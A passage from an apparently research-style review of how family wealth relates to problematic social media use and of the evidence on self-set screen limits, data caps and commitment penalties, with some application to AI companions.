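The association with life ratings was clearly stronger among poorer adolescents in the Anglo-Celtic, Nordic, Western European and Central-Eastern European countries. The estimate for the Caucasus and Black Sea region was about as large but less certain, and the Mediterranean countries showed no reliable difference. The association differed statistically significantly between rich and poor adolescents in 14 of 43 individual countries for life ratings and in 7 for complaints.

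Generous welfare states do not obviously offer protection, since the gradient in life ratings appears in the Nordic countries but not in the Mediterranean ones. Celik and Gracia found that problematic use was most strongly associated with poor well-being in countries with middling income inequality, while the association was similar in the most and least unequal countries. They conclude that the gap between rich and poor adolescents is stable across levels of national inequality, but their test supports this for life satisfaction and not for complaints, where the gap varied.

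Age makes a bigger difference than wealth. Gracia and colleagues found that in most regions the association between problematic use and complaints was 20–35% stronger among 11- and 12-year-olds than among 15- and 16-year-olds. Older adolescents are more likely to have problematic use, as Lenzi and colleagues found, but each symptom is associated with more distress among younger ones.

The association also became stronger between 2018 and 2022. In countries that took part in both rounds, each symptom was associated with a life rating 0.177 points lower in 2018 and 0.217 points lower in 2022. This 0.04 increase is larger than the 0.025 difference between the richest and poorest groups. The increase was about the same at every level of wealth, so the gap between rich and poor did not widen.

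### Whether problematic use causes the harm

Students answered each of these school surveys only once, so the surveys can't show whether problematic use or unhappiness came first. Unhappy adolescents may turn to social media for relief. If poorer adolescents have fewer other ways to cope, their problematic use could be more strongly associated with unhappiness even if it harms them no more than it harms richer adolescents.

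The measures also overlap, because one of the nine questions is about using social media to escape negative feelings and two are about arguments or serious conflict over it. A yes to any of these is already partly a sign of unhappiness. A student who fills in the questionnaire in a bad mood may also report more problems of every kind. Both effects could make the association look stronger than it is, while careless or random answers would make it look weaker. If poorer students gave more careless or random answers, the true gradient would be larger than the published one.

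The wealth scale counts possessions, including computers, rather than income, so families that score as rich also have more screens at home. Being in the top third also means something different in Kazakhstan than in Norway. The gradient therefore reflects a family's position within its country and can't show whether an absolute lack of money matters.

Studies that follow the same children over time deal with some of these problems. *Digital use and socioeconomic inequalities in adolescent well-being* (Bohnert and Gracia, 2023) uses data from the Growing Up in Ireland study, which surveyed 7,685 young people born in 1998 at ages 9, 13 and 17 or 18. It compares each child with themselves at other ages, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as temperament.

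*Digital privilege?*, The Mental Elf's summary of the study, reports that screen time rose more among adolescents of lower socioeconomic status and that the gap widened from age 13. In that group, more screen time was associated with more social and emotional difficulties (coefficients from 0.016 to 0.035). In the higher-status group, only heavy use was associated with these difficulties (coefficient 0.017). Learning activities on screens were associated with better school performance only among higher-status adolescents.

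This gradient is much steeper than the one in the school surveys, but the Irish study measured hours of use, while the school surveys measured symptoms of problematic use among students who used social media about equally often. Longer use may go with worse outcomes among poorer adolescents partly because more of their hours are unwanted, or because they spend the time differently.

The method can't account for influences that change over time. For example, if a parent loses a job, a child may become both more distressed and more attached to a screen. Low mood may also lead to more screen time, as The Mental Elf points out. The data end in 2016, before short videos became common and long before AI companions.

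Bohnert compared Irish 9-year-olds surveyed in 2007/08 with others surveyed in 2017/18. Use differed by social background, but the association between use and well-being did not differ by background or between boys and girls. The gap in harm may open up only in adolescence, when parents have less say over what their children do online. But this study compared different children at a single age, so the difference in method could also explain the result.

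*Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* reviews 267 longitudinal studies of people under 25. It describes problematic use as more strongly linked to later distress when young people also face family conflict and other adversity offline. This fits the idea that the harm associated with overuse depends on people's circumstances, although adversity isn't the same as low income. Only 40 of the studies came from low- and middle-income countries.

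In the OECD poll, adults who spent more than five hours a day on screens for personal use had 44% higher odds of poor mental well-being than those who spent one to three hours, after adjustment for age, sex, education, country, sleep, exercise and financial difficulty. The risk was higher still for unemployed or lonely people. Adults who used screens for less than an hour a day also had higher odds of low life satisfaction.

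The OECD did not test whether heavy use is linked to worse outcomes specifically among people on low incomes. Financial hardship was itself linked to poor well-being. People who struggled to make ends meet had 1.4 to 2.3 times the odds of poor well-being, depending on the measure, while people with more than five hours of screen time had 1.4 to 1.6 times the odds.

As in the school surveys, people answered the poll only once, so it does not show whether long hours of screen time make lonely people worse off or loneliness leads them to spend those hours on screens. The poll's measure of screen time also includes television.

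## Why fewer resources make limits harder to keep

Poorer people may have more trouble limiting their use of AI companions because they have fewer means of doing so. In *Digital Distraction, Attention Regulation, and Inequality*, the philosopher Kärki (2024) uses four premises to argue this about digital distraction in general.

1. People differ in how well they can ignore a distraction by will. This depends on executive functions, the mental abilities that let someone hold back an impulse, keep information in mind and switch between tasks.
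2. People also differ in how well they can keep distractions away, for example by closing a door, studying in a separate room or paying for a less distracting version of an app.
3. Both vary with social background. People from poorer families have weaker executive functions on average and are more likely to live in crowded, noisy homes.
4. Digital products have made distraction more common and more persuasive, and poorer people are more exposed to it. On average they have weaker digital skills, use the internet more passively, have a higher risk of internet addiction and spend somewhat more time on screens, which may weaken executive functions further.

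Kärki concludes that some of the resulting inequality is unfair, because nobody chooses the family they grow up in. The main example is a student from a poor family who fails a law school entrance test because unregulated digital distraction at school held back her progress in mathematics. Although the test treats every applicant alike, she did not have an equal chance to prepare for it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Kärki cites a study linking low social status to internet addiction, but Lenzi and colleagues found that family wealth alone was unrelated to problematic use in a large school survey. Screen time is also linked to weaker executive functions, but the causation could run the other way, since children who struggle to control their impulses may seek out screens. And Kärki is mainly concerned with classrooms, so applying the argument to adults who talk to AI companions is an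 inference.

The second premise is the most useful for explaining why limits fail, because it points to specific things that some people have and others lack.

### Space, time and relief

Stopping is easier when there is something else to do. People with little money may have fewer affordable ways to spend an evening and less room at home, so they give up less by staying on their phones. This is the case of less steep demand in Allcott and colleagues' model. Kärki cites research in which children in crowded homes learned less, but the effect was smaller when they had somewhere to withdraw. This suggests that space itself matters and isn't just a sign of poverty.

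The main objection is that these studies measured learning and cognitive development, not whether anyone kept to a limit. Crowding might even reduce use of AI companions, because it is hard to have an intimate conversation in a shared bedroom. An unsafe neighborhood could have a clearer effect, since a teenager who can't go out after dark has fewer alternatives to the phone. Neither Kärki nor Allcott and colleagues tested this effect.

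Irregular work could also make limits harder to keep, because a daily limit works best when one day resembles the next. A next-day delay on changing a limit, like the one in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, helps someone with a steady routine resist a passing impulse. But it is a nuisance for a warehouse worker who learns at noon that tonight's shift is canceled and can't adjust the limit in time. Someone who gets home at 2 a.m. will also find most friends asleep, while an AI companion is still available.

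Workers who receive their shifts by phone can't easily put it away. Hartford and Stein (2022), in *Attentional Harms and Digital Inequalities*, point out that people usually can't carry only the essential parts of the internet with them, so anyone who needs a phone for work also has the apps they are trying to avoid. But this is true of many well-paid jobs too, and long or unpredictable hours leave less free time for overuse. Irregular work plausibly makes limits harder to keep, but the case for this rests mostly on reasoning.

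Stress and loneliness may make the relief an app provides more valuable. Fairly direct evidence links a shortage of money to stress. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) reports a pilot study of 188 Indian farmers whose blood pressure averaged about 129/79 before the harvest, when money was short, and 122/74 after it. The study did not measure whether stressed farmers were worse at keeping to any kind of limit.

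A deeper objection is that relief is a real benefit. Hartford and Stein accept that escapism can relieve stress, and a lonely person may simply want more time with a companion. Loneliness weakens control only if it increases the time a person wants in the moment by more than it increases the time they would choose in advance. The association between loneliness and heavy use can't show whether lonely people have less control or simply want more time.

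### Knowing the tools and having help

People can't use a setting they have never heard of. *A Need for Considering Digital Inequality When Studying Social Media Use* (Büchi and Hargittai, 2022) reviews research finding that digital skills consistently vary with social background. Kärki adds that growing up with the internet doesn't remove the difference, because parents' social status predicts young people's online skills better than their generation does.

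The most relevant evidence is a study, cited by Hartford and Stein, that used education as a stand-in for social status. People with little education and people with a lot both recognized that they wasted time online, but highly educated people were much more likely to do something about it.

Money can help people keep limits too. Hartford and Stein mention paid site blockers, ad-free premium services and devices that cut off the internet at set hours. They also argue that iPhones give their owners more control over apps than cheaper Android phones do. That seems overstated, since Allcott and colleagues built their limit function for Android.

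Their experiment also provides the main evidence against skills as an explanation. With guided help, people without a degree benefited from limits about as much as graduates did. If skill matters, it probably matters most in finding the tool and setting it up. A lack of skill would then be one of the easier causes to fix. Büchi and Hargittai also caution that the few studies of digital harms, unlike those of digital benefits, give mixed results on social status.

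Friends and family can help by noticing when someone has been online all evening and suggesting something else or taking the phone away. Parents can also impose limits on a child directly. Lenzi and colleagues found a link between more support and less problematic use, which is consistent with this. But the effect could also run the other way, since someone absorbed in an app may neglect friends and lose their support.

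Friends also cause some of the use, as the pressure to reply quickly reported in Gui and Büchi's survey suggests. An AI companion creates less of this pressure, so the protection friends offer might matter more with companions than with social media. People with little support may also gain the most from a companion and want to use it more.

### Whether money worries drain mental capacity

According to a more ambitious theory, being short of money itself makes people worse at controlling their attention, because constantly thinking about bills and debts leaves less mental capacity for everything else. If so, a poorer person would have more trouble keeping to a limit than a richer one with the same home, skills and friends.

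Mani and colleagues tested the theory in two settings. At a New Jersey mall, they asked 101 shoppers to imagine a financial problem, such as a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, and to think it over while taking two tests. One, Raven's matrices, measures reasoning with visual patterns. The other requires people to override their first impulse and press a key on the opposite side.

Richer and poorer shoppers scored about equally well after reading about small bills. After large ones, the poorer shoppers did much worse, while the richer shoppers' scores barely changed. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same numbers in problems unrelated to money, so anxiety about arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. It did appear in another experiment that paid 25 cents for each correct answer, and the poorer shoppers earned 18% less.

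The second setting was rural Tamil Nadu, where the researchers tested 464 sugarcane farmers before and after harvest. These farmers receive most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterward. They solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 Raven's problems before the harvest and 5.45 after it, and their time on a test of impulse control fell from 146 seconds to 131.

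Mani and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. At the first test, 316 farmers had finished harvesting but had not yet been paid, and their results were similar, so hard physical work does not explain the difference. Another 100 farmers first took the tests after the harvest and did about as well on the Raven's problems as those who had taken them before. The researchers compared the effect to losing a night's sleep, or about 13 IQ points.

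Critics soon questioned the statistics of the mall experiments. In *Response to Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"* (2013), Mani and colleagues replied that the result held when they used each shopper's income instead of dividing the sample into rich and poor.

Later evidence has been less favorable to the wider theory. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies online, with samples 2.5 times the original size. Only four gave statistically significant results. Three of the four asked people to imagine or experience a financial constraint and then make a financial or consumer decision. Scarcity had little effect on cognitive ability, the outcome that matters most for self-control.

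In *Correction for O'Donnell et al.* (2022), the team withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original, and noted that two of the original studies had found no effect. That leaves four successes out of 19 replications, or out of 17 without those two. Several of the researchers behind the scarcity theory objected in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They had found errors in how O'Donnell and colleagues analyzed replications of their work, but correcting these hardly changed the estimates.

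O'Donnell and colleagues did not retest the farmers, and reading about scarcity online is a weak substitute for being in debt. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original question by combining 26 results from experiments and natural experiments in which the amount of money people had actually changed. Having more money was associated with an average improvement in test performance of 0.06 standard deviations, or about one IQ point, but the evidence was too weak to say whether there was any effect.

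The results also varied by method. Studies that gave people cash with no conditions found a small benefit (0.08 standard deviations), though this depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. Studies that compared people before and after payday found essentially no benefit, and results from the harvest studies varied too much to support a conclusion. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* found similar variation within a single experiment in rural China, where thinking about urgent expenses lowered Raven's scores in Yunnan (from 61.5% to 54.6%) but not in Shaanxi.

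Poorer people score lower on cognitive tests on average. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, a largely correlational meta-analysis, reports a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, which shrinks by 60% after accounting for education. Schooling and other long-term differences therefore probably matter more than how much money someone has this month. Lasting poverty could still have effects that a single payment doesn't undo. But a temporary drain on mental capacity is too uncertain to be a main explanation for why limits fail, and none of these experiments measured whether people kept to a limit.

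### Meeting fewer temptations

A related dispute about scarcity shows how easily unequal exposure can be mistaken for weak self-control. In a 2012 experiment by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, people played a shooting game called Angry Blueberries. "Rich" players had 15 shots per level and "poor" players had 3. Some players could borrow shots, but each borrowed shot took two from their remaining budget. The poor players borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich players 2%, and the researchers concluded that scarcity makes people neglect the drawbacks of borrowing.

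tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, reanalyzed the data. Poor players ran out of shots and had to decide whether to borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When they did face the decision, the poor players declined 31% of the time and the rich players never did. The rich players faced it so rarely that this difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the poor players were worse at resisting. They just had to resist far more often.

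Studies of everyday life give a similar picture. Trait self-control is a person's general tendency to act in line with their goals, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. To study how it works day to day, they contact people at random moments and ask what they want and whether it conflicts with their other goals. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) used this method with 205 adults, who wore beepers for a week and gave 7,827 reports of desires.

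People with high self-control seem to have less to resist. In *Beyond Resistance* (2026), they reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and they gave in selectively, when it did little damage. *Yes, but are they happy?* likewise attributes part of their greater happiness to avoiding such conflicts. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht followed people over a semester and found that whether they reached their goals depended on how often they met temptations, not on how much they resisted. Merely experiencing temptation also left people feeling drained.

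If avoiding temptation works better than fighting it, people's surroundings matter more. Someone who lives in a single room can't leave their phone in another one. Spending the evening at a choir or a gym class takes money, transport and perhaps a babysitter. Hartford and Stein note that many Silicon Valley workers send their children to schools with little technology, and they warn that such settings could become a luxury. People without these options may need far more willpower than people who have them, and may still exceed their limits.

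This connection between self-control and resources is an inference, since the studies of daily temptation did not test the effect of giving people more space or money. Some ways of avoiding temptation, such as turning off notifications, are also free. The questionnaires may partly measure circumstances rather than a trait, because someone with a quiet home and a predictable week will find it easier to report being disciplined. *Beyond Resistance* also leaves open whether people avoid temptation deliberately or as a by-product of good planning.

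### Preferences, benefits and reporting

Poorer people may use an app more because they like it more, or because they get more from it as cheap company or entertainment, so differences between groups don't necessarily mean that anyone is failing to keep limits. To the objection that people should be free to attend to whatever they choose, Kärki replies that children can't make fully informed choices about their own development. That reply is convincing for a ten-year-old in a classroom, but much weaker for an adult who has thought about it and wants to spend the evening online.

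Preferences aren't entirely separate from resources, though. Büchi and Hargittai argue that people's tastes partly reflect their social position and skills, and that nobody can determine for everyone which preferences are good. A limit based on what researchers think poorer people would want if their lives were better could easily become condescending.

Social groups may also differ in how they report overuse. In the study that Hartford and Stein cite, highly educated people were more likely to see time online as a threat to their personal development. They might therefore report overuse at a level that others consider normal, which would hide a real disadvantage among less-educated people. Poorer people might also be more or less embarrassed about their use, so the error could go in either direction.

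To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare planned with logged use and then randomly give some people a resource they lack.

| Explanation | Planned use among poorer people | Logged use beyond the plan | Likely effect of providing the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different preferences | Higher | Similar to richer people | Little change |
| Different benefits | Higher | Similar to richer people | Planned and actual use fall together |
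| Different reporting | Similar | Similar, even if questionnaires show a gap | Little change in logged use |
| Fewer resources | Similar or higher | Larger than among richer people | Use beyond the plan falls |

More than one explanation could be true at once. Comparing people's use with their plans can also be misleading. Someone who has failed to cut down for years may stop trying and plan on four hours a day because that is what always happens. Their logged use would then match their plan, and they would appear to have perfect control. Researchers would have to ask people about their plans again after providing the resource, to see whether their aims had changed.

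Adding phone logs to an existing trial of cash payments would be a fairly cheap way to start. But cash changes many things at once, so if overuse fell, researchers would not know whether the cause was a quieter home, a night out or fewer worries. To separate the causes, they would need trials that offer one thing at a time, such as predictable shifts, a place to go in the evening or half an hour of help with phone settings.

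## Limits that users set for themselves

Help with phone settings would probably be the cheapest of these resources to provide, since most of the tools already exist and many are free. Stricter tools generally reduce use more, but few people turn on even the mildest ones unless someone helps them or the company turns them on for everyone. Uptake (the share of people offered a tool who use it) therefore matters at least as much as how well the tool works.

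### How the tools work and where they fail

Some tools only give information. Others are commitment devices, limits or penalties that people accept in advance to restrain their later behavior.

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage display | Shows time spent on each app | Leaves every decision to the user |
| Reminder | Suggests a break after a set time | One tap dismisses it |
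| Timer with override | Closes the app, but lets the user continue | People extend it when tempted |
| Delay before opening | Makes the user wait before an app opens | Helps only if the urge fades during the wait |
| Hard block | Closes the app with no override | Also blocks use that the person needs |
| Paid commitment | Takes money if the person breaks the limit | People may pick too small a penalty and lose it |
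| Capped data plan | Cuts off mobile data at a daily amount | Hardly restricts activities that use little data |

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, in addition to any effect of the usage display. Every participant had the display, so the experiment can't show whether displays reduce use.

Reminders interrupt people while they use an app, but people seem to get used to them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, describes a trial of smartwatch prompts. Screen time fell at first, but the effect shrank over two weeks.

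A timer goes further by closing the app, but most built-in timers, such as Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let the user override them immediately. They may still help, since *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) cites research by Hoong in which Apple's limits reduced time in the apps they covered. The paper adds that people override or disable restrictions when they think a notification is important or fear missing out.

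Delays rely on the idea that temptation is strongest for what a person can have right now, so someone who has to wait two minutes may choose more as they would have chosen in advance. Apps such as One Sec add a short wait before another app opens and offer the user the chance to abandon the attempt. *Before You Scroll Again* reports that One Sec cut actual app openings by 57% over six weeks in a field experiment with 280 people. That is a large effect, but it measures openings rather than time spent, and someone who opens an app half as often may stay longer each time. Grüning and Popova (2025), in *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?*, registered a trial that compares a delay before opening with one after a set amount of use.

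A delay might not work as well with an AI companion, because loneliness at midnight probably lasts longer than the urge to check Instagram, which may pass in two minutes.

Users cannot override hard blocks, such as those the computer program Freedom places on websites. *SwitchTube* (2026), which proposes limits whose strictness users can adjust, reports that tools generally reduce screen time more when they are stricter or create more friction.

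However, Allcott and colleagues point out that people may regret a limit they can't relax and abandon the tool altogether. This problem is likely to be worse for people who work irregular shifts.

Allcott and colleagues are studying this trade-off with the five versions of their limits. Depending on the version, people could extend the limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Every version warned them five minutes and one minute before time ran out. The forthcoming analysis could show whether a short wait gives most of the benefit of a hard block without locking people out when they need an app.

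### When a limit becomes an allowance

A limit can also increase use. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin (2023). In most of the controlled experiments, participants had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull paid task, such as transcribing text. Some first set a time limit on the fun activity, with a reminder to appear when the limit was reached. They usually spent as long on it as people with no limit, or longer.

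In one experiment, limits increased the time participants spent, but only 8% realized this, and 51% believed the limits had reduced it. The researchers think this happens because people treat a limit as a budget, so someone who allows themselves four minutes of Pinterest feels free to use all four.

Very low limits did work. When the researchers randomly assigned some people to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds, those people spent less time on the fun activity than people without a limit. In a separate test, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a limit in the app and used it for two more. Only the 29% who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes a day, reduced their use. They chose that limit themselves, so they may have been more determined to cut back than the others.

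These results seem to contradict the 16% reduction in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but the limits in that experiment were mostly below people's current use and closed the app when time ran out, while Silverman and colleagues mostly tested reminders. Five minutes of Pinterest in a study also doesn't represent an evening at home well. Still, as Nesi notes, a default 60-minute reminder could encourage a teenager who normally watches TikTok for half an hour to watch more.

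### Pooled results

In the main meta-analysis of these tools, *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023) reviewed 62 papers, 37 of which evaluated a tool. They combined the results on time spent and found a "small to medium effect," which by the usual convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations.

Even this may be too optimistic about lasting change. Nearly all the evaluations were short and generally lacked features such as control groups and later follow-up. If people try hardest in the first days, as the smartwatch trial suggests, a short study will overstate the effect. The review's search ended in June 2021, so it leaves out newer tools.

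A more recent review, *Effectiveness of Interventions for Internet, Smartphone, and Gaming Addictions* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), reports far larger effects, but from a different kind of help. It combined 29 meta-analyses, mostly of psychological therapy and exercise programs for people who already had excessive or problematic use. Symptoms fell by an average of 1.44 standard deviations, or 1.09 after a correction for studies that may be missing because they found weaker effects. For psychological programs aimed at smartphone use, the reduction was 0.41 standard deviations.

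There are reasons to doubt the larger averages. Zhang and colleagues rated the methods of 25 of the 29 meta-analyses as critically low in quality and the other four as low. The outcome was a symptom questionnaire score, and people may answer more favorably after weeks in a program, whereas Monge Roffarello and De Russis looked at time spent. The review gives some reason to offer therapy to people with serious problems, but it does not show whether a timer would help them.

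Cutting phone use can also have side effects. In a field experiment with Pocket Points, a self-commitment app for students, Lusher found that app use was associated with better grades. Users also spent less time studying outside class, perhaps because some got more out of their lectures.

### Uptake times effect

A tool's average effect on everyone offered it depends on how many people use it:

average reduction = uptake × average reduction among users

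In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, 89% of people offered limits set them, and the average reduction among everyone offered limits was 22 minutes a day. If the tool didn't affect people who left it off, those who set limits saved about 22 / 0.89 = 24.7 minutes a day each.

Uptake can be far lower when people have to find a tool themselves. In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, an optional reminder to pause after a set time. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document that lawyers for four US states suing Meta produced in August 2026. Mosseri testified that the reminders had helped, but much less than the company had hoped.

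*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites an even lower figure of 0.4% from court filings. The two figures may refer to different dates or groups of users. Before the launch, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use the feature.

Around the time Take a Break launched, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on. Only 1.8% of teenagers used it, so about 1.6% of teenagers kept it on. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never published the 1.8% figure.

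George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told the court that Instagram's well-being team had wanted the reminder on by default for younger teenagers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* that the team was refused because of the likely effect on Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. In late 2024 Meta made the reminder the default for all teen accounts, and Mosseri argued that this made the earlier uptake figure irrelevant.

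On TikTok, defaults solve only part of the problem. TikTok turned on a daily time-limit reminder by default in 2023, and between 77% and 91% of users adopted it between January 2024 and January 2025, according to an expert report that Chapman and Steinberg cite. Adoption was about 1.5% for optional screen-time breaks and between 0.7% and 1.8% for optional sleep reminders. Lack of interest doesn't fully explain these low rates, because between 20% and 59% of users in TikTok's own research wanted more tools to manage their time. Only 37% knew that such tools existed, and another expert counted seven steps to change the settings.

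But the default prompt barely changed how long people stayed. *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that in TikTok's tests, a prompt at 60 minutes cut use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. People can simply dismiss a prompt. An internal TikTok study of its break videos found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them.

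The table applies the formula to these figures. The second and third rows are hypothetical and show what Allcott and colleagues' limits would achieve if uptake were as low as it was for Take a Break.

| Tool | Uptake | Minutes saved per user, per day | Average minutes saved per person offered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits with guided set-up | 89% | 24.7 | 22 |
| Same limits at Take a Break's uptake | 1.8% | 24.7 | 0.4 |
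| Same, if each user saved twice as much | 1.8% | 49.4 | 0.9 |
| TikTok's default 60-minute prompt | 77–91% | 1.6–1.9 | 1.5 |

The third row covers the case where the few people who seek out a tool are especially motivated and gain more from it. Even then, the average saving is under a minute. To match the guided experiment, a tool with 1.8% uptake would have to save each user more than 20 hours a day.

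The last row is rough because the uptake and the test results come from different periods. For TikTok's prompt, "uptake" means only that the setting was on, not that anyone acted on it. Break reminders in chatbots could likewise be switched on but ignored.

TikTok's low figure may partly reflect how large a drop in use the company was willing to accept. Chapman and Steinberg quote an internal message saying that TikTok could accept a 5% drop in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users, and they interpret this as a limit on how well the tools could work. Allyn and colleagues report that one project manager wrote of the time-limit feature that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

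Some evidence conflicts on the size of the effect. Chapman and Steinberg cite an expert who found that TikTok's screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends. These figures may come from different tools or from heavier users. If TikTok did limit reductions in use to 5%, only people who started at 200 minutes a day or more could have cut 10 minutes. The top tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds exceed that, spending more than four hours a day on the app.

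Most of the released documents support the states and families suing the companies, and the companies have had less chance to present their own evidence. TikTok accused the reporters of taking outdated documents out of context. But Mosseri did not dispute that few people used Take a Break, and the gap at TikTok between high uptake of the default and low uptake of optional tools is too large to depend on the exact figures.

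### Daily data caps in Mumbai

A person who buys a capped data plan has to decide only once to limit their use. *The Digital Lives of the Poor* (Ramdas and Sungu, 2024) tested such a plan with 929 smartphone users in Mankhurd, a very poor neighborhood of Mumbai. About half were unemployed or worked for daily wages. For 12 weeks, the researchers randomly gave participants either 14 gigabytes of data every four weeks or half a gigabyte every day. Both plans provided the same total, but people with the daily cap couldn't use data meant for later days.

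Before assigning the plans, Ramdas and Sungu asked people which they would prefer. At the same price, 75% preferred the daily cap, and 44% still did if it cost 10% more. People with lower scores on a self-control questionnaire or more fear of missing out were more likely to want the cap. For comparison, 60% preferred to receive potato chips in daily portions, but only 46% preferred this for shampoo, which few people are tempted to overuse.

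Some people may instead have wanted the daily cap to avoid running out of data unexpectedly, since about half did not know how to check how much they had left. The first survey's answers were also hypothetical, but in a follow-up with 474 people, the researchers gave each person a one-in-five chance of receiving the plan they chose. Even more people chose the cap, although fewer of them stuck with it at the higher price.

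The cap reduced social media use by about 9 minutes a day, from an average of 30 on the standard plan, and people checked social media about three fewer times a day. Total phone time did not fall. Time on communication apps rose by about 9 minutes, nearly all of it in the app for ordinary phone calls.

This could still be a success if the standard is whether people keep to the use they would choose in advance. People on the standard plan watched more YouTube in the first two weeks and then cut back, apparently because they were short of data. In the second two weeks they also opened fewer of the researchers' WhatsApp invitations to free health sessions (80%, down from 89%). People with the cap kept opening about 88%, and over the whole experiment they were 27% more likely to attend a session.

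The 228 people who had preferred the standard plan seemed to benefit from the cap as well. Ramdas and Sungu found no clear evidence that this group gained less access to information than those who wanted the cap. Estimates for a group this small are imprecise, but the result is what one would expect if some people don't recognize their own self-control problems. It raises the question of whether to give people a limit they didn't ask for.

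The cap made no overall difference to sleep, loneliness or depression. Happiness appeared to rise among people aged 26 and over and fall among younger people. Migrants from other Indian states reported less loneliness. The researchers had no strong expectations about these age and migration comparisons, so these results are best treated as leads for further research.

A data cap would probably do little to limit use of an AI companion. Text conversations use far less data than video, so half a gigabyte would allow many hours of chatting. A cap might even lead people to spend more time with a companion once they no longer had enough data to stream videos.

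### Commitments that people break

Losing data for the rest of the day is a mild penalty, but commitments that put money at stake can go badly wrong for poor people. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested one such commitment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. The experiment was about saving money rather than screen use, but it shows how people choose penalties for their future selves.

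A bank gave all the clients in a study a savings plan and an ordinary account. It also offered half of them an account that required regular deposits toward a goal, such as school fees or house repairs. These clients chose their own penalty for missing the plan, and the money would go to charity. Another quarter were offered an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount. The rest received only the plan and the ordinary account.

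The deposit account increased bank savings by an average of 429 pesos (about $10) per person offered it, including those who turned it down, compared with 148 pesos for the locked account. But only 27% accepted the offer, and 55% of those who did broke their commitment and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Only about 12 of every 100 people offered the account completed their plan. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, so few of those clients had saved much to make up for the loss.

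Naivete can explain both the low uptake and the broken commitments. Suppose someone wants to stop using an app at 11 p.m., but when the time comes, continuing will be worth $4 to them. Only a penalty above $4 will make them stop.

- A fully naive person expects no urge, sees no need for a penalty and declines the offer.
- A partly naive person expects an urge worth $3 and chooses a penalty of $3.50. At 11 p.m. they keep going, so they lose the time and the money.
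- A fully aware person chooses a penalty of $5 and stops. Or they decline, because they might have to use the app in an emergency and don't want to risk $5.

In this example, the partly naive person underestimates the urge by a quarter, about the same error that Allcott and colleagues estimated for phone use. A small mistake is enough to turn a useful penalty into a pure loss. A higher penalty would work, but the person has no reason to choose one, since it seems unnecessary and they would lose more if something went wrong.

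John's data fit this explanation. Among people with similar self-control problems, those who were more aware of their problems were less likely to open the account. When they did open it, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. John measured awareness indirectly, by combining people's choices between money now and later with how tempted they said they felt, so the evidence is only suggestive.

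Most clients either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. If bad luck, such as lost work or an illness in the family, had caused the defaults, they should have occurred at every stage. John also considers the possibility that some clients defaulted early because they had second thoughts after a persuasive sales visit.

People often break commitments in other areas. In John's review of other studies, only 20% of people who bet on losing weight won, and 34% of smokers who put savings at stake passed a nicotine test after six months. People who fail may still benefit, for example by losing half the weight they planned to. The smoking contract raised the quit rate by 3 percentage points among everyone offered it.

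Financial penalties are an especially risky way to help poorer people limit their app use. A fixed penalty deters them more, but also hurts them more when it fails, and an unpredictable income or work schedule makes failure more likely. A free timer does little good if the user overrides it, but the user loses no money.

### Who gains

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the people who most wanted to change benefited most from limits. This helps explain why advertising tools alone may not achieve much. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) reports a survey in which 38.5% of respondents did not try to limit their phone use. Most did not use or know about apps that could help, and a common reason for not using one was not wanting to be restricted.

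Very little of the evidence is broken down by income or education. Of the digital experiments above, only the one by Allcott and colleagues reports effects by education. Ramdas and Sungu recorded education and a rough measure of income, but the group comparisons they report are by plan preference, fear of missing out, age and migration. The uptake figures from court cover teenagers or all users and are not broken down by family background. The closest evidence on uptake is the study Hartford and Stein cite, in which highly educated people were more likely to do something about time they felt they wasted online.

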